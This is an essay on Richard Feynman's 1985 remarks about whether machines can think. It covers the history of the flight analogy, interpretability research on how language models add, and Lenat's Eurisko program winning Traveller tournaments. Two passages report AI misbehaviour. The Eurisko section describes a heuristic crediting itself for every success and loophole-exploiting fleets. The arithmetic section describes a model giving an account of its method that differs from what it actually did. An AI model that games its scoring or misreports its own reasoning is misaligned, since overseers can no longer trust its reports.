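# Richard Feynman's 1985 answer on whether machines can think

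## Feynman, computers and the flight comparison before September 1985

On 26 September 1985, after the American physicist Richard Feynman gave a lecture on how computers work, a listener asked him whether a machine would ever think like human beings and be more intelligent than they are. Feynman replied that machines would not think like people, just as airplanes do not fly like birds, but that they could outdo people at particular tasks and already did in arithmetic. People still quote his answer because so much of it sounds current. Veisdal (2019), in *Richard Feynman on Artificial General Intelligence*, marveled at how close Feynman had come to describing machine learning, and Open Culture's *Will Machines Ever Truly Think?* returned to the clip forty years later.

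Feynman (1918–1988) won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1965 and taught at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). By 1985 he had worked with computing machinery on and off for four decades, though he was not a computer scientist. His remark about airplanes was a version of the flight comparison, the argument that a machine can match or beat a natural ability without copying how nature does it. Writers on computing had been likening thinking machines to flying machines since at least the 1970s, and probably since about 1960.

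### Los Alamos, Caltech and Thinking Machines

The first computers Feynman worked with were people. At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, a "computer" was someone who operated a mechanical calculator, and Feynman supervised them, as Hillis recalled in his 1989 memoir, *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine*. In 1944 Feynman also took over the group that used IBM machines to calculate how much energy different designs of the implosion bomb would release. The machines were multipliers, adders, sorters and collators, and somebody had to plan how work passed between them. According to Hey (1999), in *Richard Feynman and computation*, the group finished three calculations in the nine months before Feynman took charge and nine in the three months after, by running two or three problems through the machines at the same time. Managers therefore concluded that one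 problem took about two weeks and allowed a month for the last and most important one, so Feynman's team had to work out how to split a single calculation into parts that could run side by side.

His interest revived in the 1970s. In 1974 the computer scientist Ed Fredkin came to Caltech for a year, agreeing to teach Feynman computer science in exchange for lessons in quantum mechanics. Later in the decade Feynman's son Carl began studying computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the fall of 1981 Feynman began teaching a course called "The Physics of Computation" with his Caltech colleagues John Hopfield, a physicist working on neural networks, and Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design. Feynman had cancer and missed much of the first year, which Hopfield remembered as "a disaster". After a second year the three decided that they had enough material for three courses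 and stopped teaching together. Feynman's course, on the potentialities and limitations of computing machines, began in the fall of 1983. Gerald Sussman, a prominent AI researcher visiting from MIT, helped him develop it. Hey reports that, in return, Feynman had lunch with Sussman after the lectures.

That same year Feynman took a summer job at Thinking Machines Corporation. W. Daniel Hillis, then a graduate student at MIT, had told him over lunch that he planned to found the company to build a computer with a million processors working at once. Feynman called it "positively the dopiest idea I ever heard" but agreed to join by the end of the meal. The company's product, the Connection Machine, grew out of Hillis's wish for a computer fast enough to solve commonsense reasoning problems.

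Feynman's assignment was the router, the circuitry that carried messages between processors. The engineers concluded that each chip needed seven message buffers. Feynman treated the circuit as a continuous physical system, wrote differential equations for quantities such as the average number of 1s in a message address, and got five. The company ignored him until the chips proved too big to manufacture, then cut the number of buffers to five. The machine ran its first program in April 1985, with 64,000 processors instead of a million. Feynman continued to work at the company on and off for about five years.

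### Rules and networks

Researchers in the early 1980s had two different ideas of how to make a machine intelligent. Most worked on symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge as symbols and explicit rules, and the program reasons by applying the rules. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a friend of Feynman's, was one of its pioneers. A smaller group worked on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Such a program can learn to recognize the letter A from many examples of it, without anyone writing a rule.

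Neural networks had attracted enthusiasm around 1960, but it faded. Mjolsness (2022), in *Feynman on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, with Updates*, partly blames the reception of *Perceptrons*, a book in which Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of connections had serious limits. Readers took the result as evidence against the whole approach, and funding and interest declined. By 1983, in Hillis's words, studying neural networks was "about as fashionable as studying ESP".

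Hopfield was among the few trying to revive them, and his design shows what drew physicists in. In its simplest form each unit $i$ has a state $s_i$, either +1 (on) or −1 (off), and a number $T_{ij}$ gives the strength and sign of the connection between units $i$ and $j$. During training the network receives a set of patterns, and each $T_{ij}$ moves toward a multiple of the average of $s_i s_j$ over those patterns, so that units which usually agree come to reinforce one another. The quantity

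$$E = -\sum_{i<j} T_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

plays the part that energy plays in a magnet, and learned patterns sit at its low points. When a new input arrives, say a smudged A, the units switch on and off until $E$ can fall no further. They settle, if all goes well, into the learned pattern that the input most resembles. The result is a memory that finds things by likeness and needs no address.

When Thinking Machines started a seminar to find uses for its computer, Feynman invited Hopfield to give the first talk. Feynman then worked out how to run Hopfield's network on the Connection Machine, using one processor to simulate each unit and storing the connection strengths as numbers in memory. All the units could update at the same time, so no processor was idle, and Hillis estimated that the machine would run the network hundreds of times faster than a conventional computer.

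As Eric Mjolsness remembers it, Feynman's hopes went well beyond pattern memory. Mjolsness was Hopfield's doctoral student and a teaching assistant on the computing course from 1983 to 1985. His duties included running the tape recorder, and he attended many of the lunches afterward. In his account, Feynman dreamed of training, shaping or perhaps evolving a neural network into a full artificial intelligence with vision and language. The details were sketchy. The machine, which Feynman called "she", would be like a person and would master one skill after another as a baby does, while doting scientists supplied the right tasks in the right order.

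Sussman thought the plan naive. He knew the AI literature better than anyone else at Caltech, and to him it sounded like the learning machines of the late 1950s and early 1960s, which had not succeeded. The record of neural networks up to that point supported him. But symbolic AI was also losing funding and confidence, so he could not settle the matter by pointing to his own side's achievements. Feynman said Sussman's "problem is he knows too much", meaning that he was too deep in current research to see that progress would come from somewhere else. Both men gave these opinions of each other only when the younger scientists at the table pressed them.

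Mjolsness says that he reconstructed all this from "decades-old fallible memory" and that others will remember it differently. He also trained in Hopfield's group and wrote after neural networks had succeeded, when it would be easy to remember Feynman as having backed them. Hillis's memoir confirms that Feynman took Hopfield's networks seriously enough to program them, and it dates from 1989, long before anyone could know that neural networks would succeed. Mjolsness is the only source for the machine raised like a child. Hey reports, however, that Hopfield found it curious that Feynman had no interest in building models of the brain. Hopfield's recollection and Mjolsness's can both be true, since someone may want a network because it learns and care little whether its units resemble nerves.

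### Birds, bicycles and submarines

Writers compared thinking machines with flying machines in print well before Feynman did. *Can Computers Think?*, a 1977 article by David H. Ahl for computer hobbyists in Creative Computing, is a clear example. It opens with Leonardo da Vinci's claim that a bird is an instrument working by mathematical law, which people could therefore reproduce. On the closing page, Ahl wrote that inventors wasted much effort on machines that flapped their wings, and that people finally flew because they came to understand aerodynamic lift, though imperfectly at first. He argued that no hand of God holds a bird up, and that if natural laws govern flight and people could learn them, then people might also learn how the brain processes information, and could then reproduce its powers of association, recognition and thought in a computer.

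Ahl used flight to argue against the view that thought is beyond the reach of science. In his account, building a thinking machine required understanding the brain, a condition that Feynman would drop.

Ahl's material predated 1977. He credited two sources, the introduction to the anthology *Computers and Thought* and a paper in the same book by Paul Armer, "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines". He did not mark which sentences came from which source, but the flight passage probably comes from one of them. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, issued Armer's paper on 30 September 1960, and the magazine *Datamation* printed it in March 1963. Those dates come from the bibliography of a declassified US National Security Agency report, written in about 1964 and excerpted by JF Ptak Science Books (2011).

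The same excerpt contains a comparison closer to Feynman's, but its example is the bicycle, which can beat a runner without running. According to the excerpt, a cyclist would be world champion at the Olympic footraces if the rules allowed bicycles, and when chess officials ban mechanical aids, it will be a sign that the machines are making progress. These texts don't establish who first made this kind of comparison.

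The best-known comparison similar to the flight one dates from November 1984, ten months before Feynman's answer, and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used it to make an entirely different point. In *The threats to computing science*, a talk at a computing conference in Austin, Texas, Dijkstra (1984) complained that the founders of the field had left it confused about its own subject. He criticized John von Neumann for drawing wild analogies between computers and brains, and Alan Turing for seeking criteria to decide whether machines can think, a question Dijkstra judged about as relevant as "whether Submarines Can Swim".

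Dijkstra wanted his audience to drop the question, not to conclude that submarines are better than fish. Later in the speech he attacked the belief that "whatever we can do, machines can do it better and cheaper", which he called the "fundamental dogma" of the computer craze. As counterevidence he cited banks that blamed the computer for bad service and authors whose manuscripts got worse once they bought word processors. People who now quote the submarine and the airplane together, as if they made one point, overlook that Dijkstra was skeptical of machine superiority and Feynman expected a fair amount of it.

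### The Tokyo answer

Feynman gave his own version of the comparison on 9 August 1985, seven weeks before the September answer, at the Nishina Memorial Lecture at Gakushuin University in Tokyo. Hey called the talk "little-known" in 1999, but a text of it, including the questions, is available as Feynman's *The Computing Machines in the Future* (2008).

The lecture was about computer hardware, including parallel computers, their energy consumption, and how small the laws of physics would let them become. At the start, Feynman set aside the effort to develop smarter machines that people could use without so much complex programming. He said that this effort often went under the name of artificial intelligence, a name he did not like. "Perhaps the unintelligent machines can do even better than the intelligent ones," he added. He first mentioned airplanes when discussing transistors. Engineers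 had once talked of a sound barrier because ordinary wings and propellers fail at the speed of sound, but aircraft designed for those conditions can fly through it. Feynman argued that very small transistors would also need new designs, and that the failure of the old designs did not show that such transistors were impossible.

Feynman gave his Tokyo answer in the question period. A listener had read in a newspaper that the nervous system works much more slowly than a computer and has much smaller units, and asked whether Feynman's future computers had anything in common with it. Feynman agreed that the two were analogous, since both contain elements that switch under the control of other elements. A nerve often fires only when more than one impulse reaches it, rather like an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. But the differences were large. Nerves switch far more slowly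 than even the transistors of 1985, and each nerve connects to a thousand others, while each transistor connects to two or three.

He then said that engineers often make up a theory of how the brain works and build a machine to match. The machine may work very well, but that doesn't show how the brain works, and engineers don't need to know this to make a very capable computer. Builders of flying machines did not have to understand how birds flap their wings or how nature designs feathers, and nobody has to understand the levers in a cheetah's legs to build a fast car. He concluded that it was "not necessary to imitate the behavior of Nature in detail" to build a device that surpasses nature's abilities in many respects.

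This conclusion is modest, because Feynman's claim that imitation is unnecessary leaves open that it might work, or even work best. The words "in detail" allow for borrowing broad principles, and "in many respects" does not mean in all respects. Ahl's version of the story also shows a gap in the comparison. Airplane builders could ignore feathers because they understood something about lift, which applies to birds and airplanes alike. Feynman named no equivalent principle for intelligence that an engineer could learn without studying brains. Birds and cheetahs show that nature's design is sometimes one of several that work, but not that this is true of thinking.

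Feynman then compared people with computers. "Your brain is very weak compared to a computer," he told the audience, and read out fifteen digits in Japanese for them to repeat. A computer could take ten thousand numbers and add them up, or return every other one in reverse order. People were better at recognizing faces. Feynman could tell at a glance who someone was, or that the person was a stranger, but a computer could not, even if it had seen many faces and people had tried to teach it. "We do not know how to make computers do that, yet," he said. The digits, the birds and the cheetah reappear in Veisdal's transcript of the September answer, in which Feynman also predicted that machines would not think like people.

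Feynman used chess as an example of a machine succeeding by its own methods. Chess programs already played better than almost everyone in the room by examining millions of possible continuations. A human master looks at only thirty or forty positions, because he recognizes patterns and knows which moves deserve attention. Go programs still played badly in 1985. Go has simpler rules than chess, but each position allows so many moves that a program could not search far enough ahead.

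Feynman's own example of Go fit the flight comparison somewhat awkwardly, because the machines lacked the very method that human masters used. That method was pattern recognition, the ability to identify a thing despite changes in how it appears. Feynman did not say that a machine would have to recognize patterns the way people do, but he called the problem perhaps more important for future computers than anything in his lecture. He left his audience with an assignment: "Make a machine to play Go effectively."

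## What Feynman said on 26 September 1985, and whether the argument holds

Feynman's September lecture introduced computers to a lay audience. About five minutes in, he objected to their name, saying that a computer "does not primarily compute", as Wailes transcribed it in *Richard Feynman (Physicist)*, but mostly files things. The blogger Nikola Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2013), highlighted Feynman's definition in *Richard Feynman on How Computers Think [or Not]*: "A glorified, high-class, very fast but stupid filing system."

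To explain how a filing system could do so much, Feynman imagined a file clerk who becomes steadily dumber and faster until an electronic circuit can do the clerk's job, according to a programmer's post in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Richard Feynman Computer Heuristics Lecture*, a collection of forum posts about the video. The textbook *Inside the Machine* credits Feynman in its section on the idea, *The File-Clerk Model of Computing*, and defines a computer as a device that reads, writes, erases and rewrites numbers in different places by following fixed rules. Feynman also talked about chess and about governments that collect information on their citizens. He left open what kind of clerk a machine could not imitate, and returned to that question in the September answer.

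### Where Feynman gave the lecture

The lecture probably took place at the Esalen Institute, a retreat center in Big Sur, California, though no dated record confirms it. Faustin Bray produced workshops for Feynman there every year from 1983 to 1986. The 1984 and 1985 workshops each lasted five days and were titled "Idiosyncratic Thinking", according to PaperbackSwap's listing for the recordings, *Idiosyncratic Thinking Workshop*. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, dates Feynman's talk "Tiny Machines" to 25 October 1984, during that year's workshop. The lecture on computers could likewise have been part of the 1985 workshop.

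Bray's company, Sound Photosynthesis, sold tapes of Feynman at Esalen, including one on "Computers from the Inside Out". The blog post *Computers from the Inside Out by Richard Feynman* (2012) gives that title to this lecture, with the same description that appears with the video elsewhere. The match between title and lecture rests on that post. The Estate of Richard Feynman lists "Computers From the Inside Out" with no date or place, and separately from the 1985 workshop video. The separate entry doesn't rule out a match, because the Estate also lists "Tiny Machines" separately, and that talk was certainly part of a workshop.

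The date is also less well supported than its frequency online suggests. It appears in an online library's entry for the lecture, *Hardware, Software and Heuristics* (1985), and on several other pages, but some of these share one promotional description and may have copied the date from one another. Wailes wrote "1984?". A commenter in the HN Theater collection noticed that Feynman was wearing a Thinking Machines T-shirt, which fits either year.

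### The wording

"Can Machines Think?" is the title of a later clip, as on the page *Richard Feynman: Can Machines Think?*. The listener had asked whether there would ever be a machine that would "think like human beings" and whether it would be more intelligent than they are. Feynman answered the two questions separately, and much of his answer depends on that distinction.

The online transcripts were made by amateurs or software, so none of them can be used to settle a disputed word. Veisdal covers only the first of Feynman's two replies. *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers both, but the page is labeled "Generated by AI" and presented as an organized version of the original. The main source for the exact wording of the second reply is therefore a text tidied by software.

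The two versions agree on most phrases but differ on one about chess. In Veisdal's transcript, Feynman imagines someone asking whether machines are better chess players than any human being, and answers "Possibly can be, yes". In the AI-tidied version, the question is whether machines are better than any human being possibly can be, and the answer is a plain yes. Only the punctuation differs, but the first answer is a hedge, while the second is a confident prediction about every player who could ever live. Both versions continue with a joke ("I'll get you" some day) and the statement that machines already played better than most people.

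Both transcripts also contain a sentence that begins "When we make a bird" and goes on to airplanes. Feynman presumably meant a flying machine, and the slip is probably his own, unless both transcripts started from the same automatic captions. His closing remark differs between them as well. Open Culture quotes him as saying that machines were showing the necessary weaknesses "of intelligence", while the AI-tidied text has "of intelligent machines". Only the first wording implies that people have these weaknesses too.

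### The first reply

Feynman first said that machines would not think like human beings. Whether they would be more intelligent, he said, depended on the definition of intelligence, and he complained about the one people seemed to be using. When a machine beats ordinary players at chess, he said, nobody is impressed, and everyone immediately asks how it would do against the masters. He called this "hard on the machine", because people talk as if each of them were equal to the masters in everything, and so expect the machine to match the best person at every task.

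He explained his "no" by saying that engineers try to make things work as efficiently as they can with the materials they have, which are different from nerves. He reused his cheetah and bird examples from Tokyo, saying that wheels are easier to build than running legs, and that airplanes have propellers or jet engines and burn gasoline. He concluded that later machines were "not going to think like people think, in that sense". Both transcripts include "in that sense", but people who quote the flight comparison tend to leave it out.

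His main example of thinking was arithmetic. He said people do it slowly, with confusion and errors, and that making computers do it more like people "would be going backwards". Yet he called the machine's arithmetic "fundamentally the same" as a person's, because the answers are equal. He also repeated his Tokyo memory test, this time with fourteen digits. Nobody could recite them, and he said a computer could handle 50,000.

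Feynman teased people for always looking for one thing they could do better than the computer, then gave several examples himself. People can recognize Jane down the street by the wiggle in her walk, or Jack by the back of his head and the way his hair flips. Nobody had turned this kind of pattern recognition into a definite procedure. Loading a computer with photographs of Jack would not be enough, because the light, the distance and the tilt of his head would be different the next time he appeared.

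Feynman then returned to the clerk whom a machine could not imitate, and gave the example of a clerk in the fingerprint department. Matching two prints is harder than it sounds because the finger may have been dirty, pressed harder or at a different angle, or grown a wart between prints. Feynman thought that computers could almost do this job but were still far too slow to be practical.

### Scratching lice

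A second listener asked whether computers could discover new ideas and relationships by themselves. Feynman said it depended on what "by themselves" meant. Computers could already prove theorems in geometry, because people had turned the search for a proof into a definite procedure, though an elaborate and dumb one. Computers could not yet do everything that a person can, but he found it very difficult to define precisely something that people do and a computer never will.

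He said people who try often add something to the task by asking whether the machine will feel good while it works, or understand what it is doing. To Feynman, this was like asking whether it will be able to "scratch the lice out of its hair" when it has neither hair nor lice. He advised looking at the result and leaving out these additions. He added that nobody still worries about machines being stronger than people, or looks for a hand movement that no machine can make. He then discussed Douglas Lenat's game-playing program, for which people had not supplied the whole procedure.

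The joke is a good answer to a critic who defines thinking so that only something with a human body or human feelings can do it. A machine fails that test by definition, so we learn nothing about its abilities. But lice are a poor comparison for understanding. Having lice makes no difference to how well a person adds, while understanding addition lets them handle unfamiliar sums, notice a wrong answer and explain the mistake. Feynman could reply that these are all results, so a critic who defines understanding this way has given the machine another task that it might learn. That is a good reply, but it makes understanding part of what a machine must achieve, so it was reasonable to ask whether the machine understands.

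Feelings are a harder case because they may not affect the result. In this case, the joke shows only that a machine's performance cannot settle whether it has feelings. A person who asks whether a machine feels anything may want to know how to treat it, and its skill at the task is irrelevant to that.

The two replies are also in tension. In the second, Feynman counts only results, but in the first he says machines won't think like people, because they get their results differently. The replies are consistent if "think like" refers to the method and "intelligent" to the achievement, which is how he divided the original question. On that reading, his no to the first part needs an argument about methods.

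### The argument and three objections

Feynman did not set the argument out formally. Written as steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers make machines work as efficiently as they can with the materials they have.
2. The materials of a computer differ from nerves.
3. When the materials differ, the most efficient design usually differs from nature's, as wheels differ from a cheetah's legs.
4. So later machines will not think the way people think.
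5. A machine with a different design can still do better than nature, as computers do at arithmetic.

The fifth step holds because one example is enough to show that something can happen. The fourth step is a prediction, and it does not follow from the weaker claim in the Tokyo answer that imitation is unnecessary.

The best defense is that Feynman never made this inference, and that he relied instead on his claim that engineers will pass over nature's design because a more efficient one is available. This repairs the logic, but the prediction then depends on that third step, which he supported with two examples from transport and one from arithmetic. Wheels work better than legs on a road but may not on a hillside covered in boulders. Engineers may also want a machine to resemble a person for its own sake, for instance in a model of human psychology, and then the efficient design is the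 one that behaves most like a person.

Another difficulty is that likeness depends on the level of description. Lift holds up both birds and airplanes, so whether an airplane "flies like a bird" depends on whether the speaker has lift or feathers in mind. Similarly, a person and a machine might both add the units, carry the one and add the tens, although one uses nerves and the other transistors. Feynman partly conceded this when he called machine arithmetic fundamentally the same as human arithmetic.

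Feynman could answer that "in that sense" limited his claim to the mechanism. But if the mechanism means only the physical parts, the claim is hardly worth making, because nobody thought computers contained nerves. The interesting version of the claim is about the sequence of steps that leads from question to answer. Researchers can now test that version on machines that learn their own methods, which Feynman had no way to do.

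The strongest objection today comes from how engineers build language models. They train them to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, most of which people wrote. Feynman reasoned from the materials of the machine, but the text is a material too, and it is full of human reasoning. When the easiest way to get a capable machine is to have it imitate what people write, the first premise no longer favors a design unlike ours and may favor one like ours.

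A defender of Feynman can say that copying a product is different from copying the process that made it. A drone could follow a swallow's path without flapping, and a system could likewise learn to produce human sentences by steps that no human takes. The flight comparison can't establish whether models work this way, so someone has to look inside them to find out.

### How language models add

Arithmetic is a good test of the argument because Feynman was so sure about it. The chips that run a language model still add in binary, much as the chips of 1985 did. But the model has no instruction to pass the numbers in a sentence to the chip's adder. Unless it can use a calculator or write out its working, it has to get the answer from the connection strengths set by its training.

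Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The researchers identified features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features activated others between the question and the answer. They found paths that ran in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit exactly. Together these give 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. The researchers had considered two other explanations beforehand, that the model had memorized a huge table of sums or that it used the longhand method taught in school.

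When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such a guide. This bears on the objection from imitation, because training on human text gave the model a human explanation but not the method it describes.

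Anthropic says that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artifact of the tools. But other researchers have found similar parts with a different technique. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some neurons tracked the last digit of the answer and others the tens digit. Another neuron responded to whether the sum was odd or even, a check that isn't part of longhand addition.

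Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more exact account. In the models they studied, the internal code for a number has the shape of a helix, like a spiral staircase. The height increases with the number, while the position around the turn repeats at regular intervals. On a circle with ten marks, for instance, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi a/10$, so that 6, 36 and 96 all point the same way. To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles, which it can do with the identity

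$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and a matching one for the sine. With 36 and 59, the last digits give 216° and 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the mark for 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. The model first represents both numbers as helices and brings them together at the position where the answer will appear. In the model they analyzed in most detail, layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. As evidence for the middle step, a helix formula with nine parameters fitted the model's internal state at some layers better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. They found the helix for the sum in three models and concluded that all three use the Clock. A good fit does not rule out other methods running alongside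 the Clock, and the separate paths Anthropic found suggest that there may be several.

No child learns to add by rotating angles, so at the level of individual steps these findings mostly favor Feynman. There are some similarities, though. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, a reader's commentary on the paper behind Anthropic's article, mentions a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, which reminded the reviewer of memorizing multiplication tables at school. Small networks trained only on sums can also learn to carry, though they do the steps in parallel.

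Feynman's prediction of a difference holds up better than his reason for it. He thought engineers would choose an efficient way to add, but nobody chose the Clock, which emerged in training as a by-product of learning to predict text. It is also far less efficient than the chip's own arithmetic, because the model performs billions of exact operations to add two small numbers. This is close to the backward step Feynman thought nobody would take, and engineers took it because they wanted a machine that could handle language.

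*Convergent Evolution* (2026), which compared how different language models represent numbers, gives some support to his premise about materials. Repeating patterns like the circles above appeared throughout, but whether a model arranged them so that they cleanly separated different kinds of number depended on its data, its design, its training method and how it split text into pieces. So what a network consists of and how it learns do shape its methods. But the shared patterns also give a critic some evidence, because systems with different designs arrived at a similar solution. The paper cites a 2024 argument that models of many kinds are converging on one statistical picture of reality. If brains are converging on it too, different materials might lead to similar thought. That is still a conjecture, and agreement among language models is weak evidence for it because they learn from much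 the same text by similar methods.

### Likeness outside arithmetic

The model's approach to other tasks looks more familiar. Anthropic's researchers gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model activated the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, and then wrote toward that word. Many human poets would also pick the rhyme first. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted the concept of green, it ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

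The model did something similar when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It activated its representation of Texas as an intermediate step, and when the researchers replaced this with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. When given a hard calculation and a suggested answer, the model sometimes worked backward from the suggestion to find steps that led to it, as people sometimes do.

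These experiments did not include human subjects, so the resemblance is to how people describe their own thinking. The addition example shows how much such a description can differ from the actual process. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a small, old model by the standards of December 2026, and newer ones may work differently. Still, the contrast between rhyming and adding counts against a flat prediction that machines will not think like people. Some methods look human and others do not, even within one model made of one set of materials, so the flight comparison cannot be used to predict which kind a given task will produce.

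## The program that won a war game and cheated its own scoring

The second listener had asked whether computers could discover new ideas by themselves, and most of Feynman's examples did not answer this question. Feynman said machines might someday forecast the weather better than people, but people would have given them the procedure. He then described a program by Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, to show what happens when nobody supplies the procedure. Lenat gave the program heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which possibilities to try first, such as an analogy or an extreme case. They do not guarantee a solution.

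In *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence*, Feynman describes a naval game that people played in California. Each player had a budget and a thick book of rules about the cost and power of guns and armor, and a calculation decided whose navy was better. When a heuristic led to a better navy, Lenat's program rated it higher and used it sooner the next time. The program won with a single enormous battleship that carried all the armor. The organizers changed the rules, and it won again with 100,000 little boats, each with one gun. In the third year they did not let Lenat play. Feynman ended by describing two bugs, one of which was a heuristic that assigned itself the credit for everything.

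The program was called Eurisko, and it did win two tournaments. Feynman got the outline of the story right but many of the details wrong. Lenat's journal article *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program's design and results, and the journalist George Johnson interviewed Lenat for a profile of the program.

### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM began with concepts from set theory, modified and combined them, and arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts among its new ones then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM's heuristics suited sets but gave poor guidance about numbers, so Lenat decided that the next program should also be able to improve its heuristics.

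Eurisko stored each concept as a unit, a kind of form with labeled slots. The unit for an energy gun, one of the game's weapons, had slots for the categories it belonged to and the kind of damage it did. Another slot pointed to a separate unit that held the gun's accuracy at short range. A slot called Worth scored the gun's usefulness on a ship from 0 to 1000. This score started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armor to make energy guns harmless. A separate slot, MyWorth, scored how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own research. That score fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and gained little from it.

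Another slot, MyCreator, recorded who had typed in the unit or, if Eurisko had made it, which heuristic was responsible. At first these slots all contained Lenat's name. As the program ran, more and more of them contained the names of heuristics.

Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could examine and rewrite another. This worked badly at first because Lenat had written each heuristic as two large blocks of code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and almost any change to a block ruined it. He got better results after dividing the code among many specialized slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3.

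For example, Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 many times, and another of its heuristics was to generalize anything that had succeeded often. The program therefore made a copy of H12 in which "and" became "or" in the test for when the rule might be relevant. The copy passed this test far more often than H12 but wasn't useful any more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

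In the war game, Eurisko designed two fleets, simulated a battle and listed the differences between winner and loser. It then framed several rules, any one of which would have favored the winning design, and checked them against the records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that followed one and broke the others. This was a form of credit assignment, deciding which rules deserve a higher score after a success. The process could produce a good rule from a mistaken explanation. When energy guns failed, Eurisko concluded that weapons useless at one range are not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was sound advice, but the guns had failed mainly because of armor.

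### The fleets of 1981 and 1982

The game was Traveller. In the tournament version, each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat counted about 50 choices per ship with roughly 10 options each, which allows some $10^{50}$ designs, and a fleet could have 100 ships.

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. After about 10,000 simulated battles, by Johnson's count, the program had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. At the 1981 championship in San Mateo, California, nearly all the opponents brought about twenty big ships much like the ones Eurisko had started with. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left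 and the enemy had one.

The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that ordinary enemies could not hit it. Eurisko had found the idea by accident, when a lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle that its side had otherwise lost. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave this ship in front, withdraw the rest for repairs and restart the battle as often as he liked. His opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

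The organizers then banned repairs, made other changes, and announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament. Eurisko had kept its more general heuristics, including one that favored designs near, but not quite at, an extreme. Its second fleet was mostly very fast, unarmored ships and still had no large weapons. Lenat added in a companion paper that a ship with massive firepower and no defense was instrumental in that fleet. Eurisko won again, this time in Maryland.

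Feynman's great battleship matches neither the 1981 nor the 1982 winning fleet, and the losers brought the giant ships. His 100,000 boats are a thousand times the 1981 limit, though flimsy boats do resemble the unarmored ships of 1982. He was right that the winning designs looked silly, since experienced players jeered at both fleets, and that the program changed its approach when the rules changed.

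The ban is doubtful as well. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers asked him not to compete again and said they would end the tournaments if he won in 1983. But in his journal article, which he revised in October 1982, he looked forward to the 1983 contest. Traveller players in the forum thread *eurisko lives* were unsure whether the organizers had asked him to leave or he had withdrawn, and others have disputed that there was any threat.

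### How much of the discovery was Eurisko's

Lenat divided the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, and added that neither could have won alone. Each morning he read the night's results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. Feynman did not mention Lenat's role, though it bears directly on the listener's question. Lenat wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs. He had never played Traveller before the tournament, so he had no expertise in the game to pass on. But this does not show how far the program would have got without his interventions.

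The game may also have been easy for any computer. According to Lenat, most battles were tactically trivial because the fleet designs decided them. A skeptic can say that any program able to simulate thousands of battles would have found a winning fleet, and that Lenat won because he used a computer.

Lenat replied that there were far too many designs to try systematically or at random, and that the game's designers had already analyzed the game by computer and concluded that about twenty behemoths were best. But the designers had used linear programming, which assumes that benefits change smoothly in proportion to costs, and the rules were full of jumps. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. A much simpler program that varied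 designs and kept the winners might have found the same trick. Lenat thought random search was unlikely to succeed, but he had not tested this.

The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, which counts against Feynman's remark that nobody else had thought of the winning design. The second victory is better evidence that Eurisko had learned something, because heuristics from the first year helped it under new rules and with little time.

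Critics have also compared Lenat's stories with the published rules and concluded that some of the stories cannot be true, such as the one about a damaged ship that sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. They generally accept that he won both tournaments with fleets designed partly by computer. For decades nobody could check much more than that, because Lenat had not released the code and said he had kept no copy.

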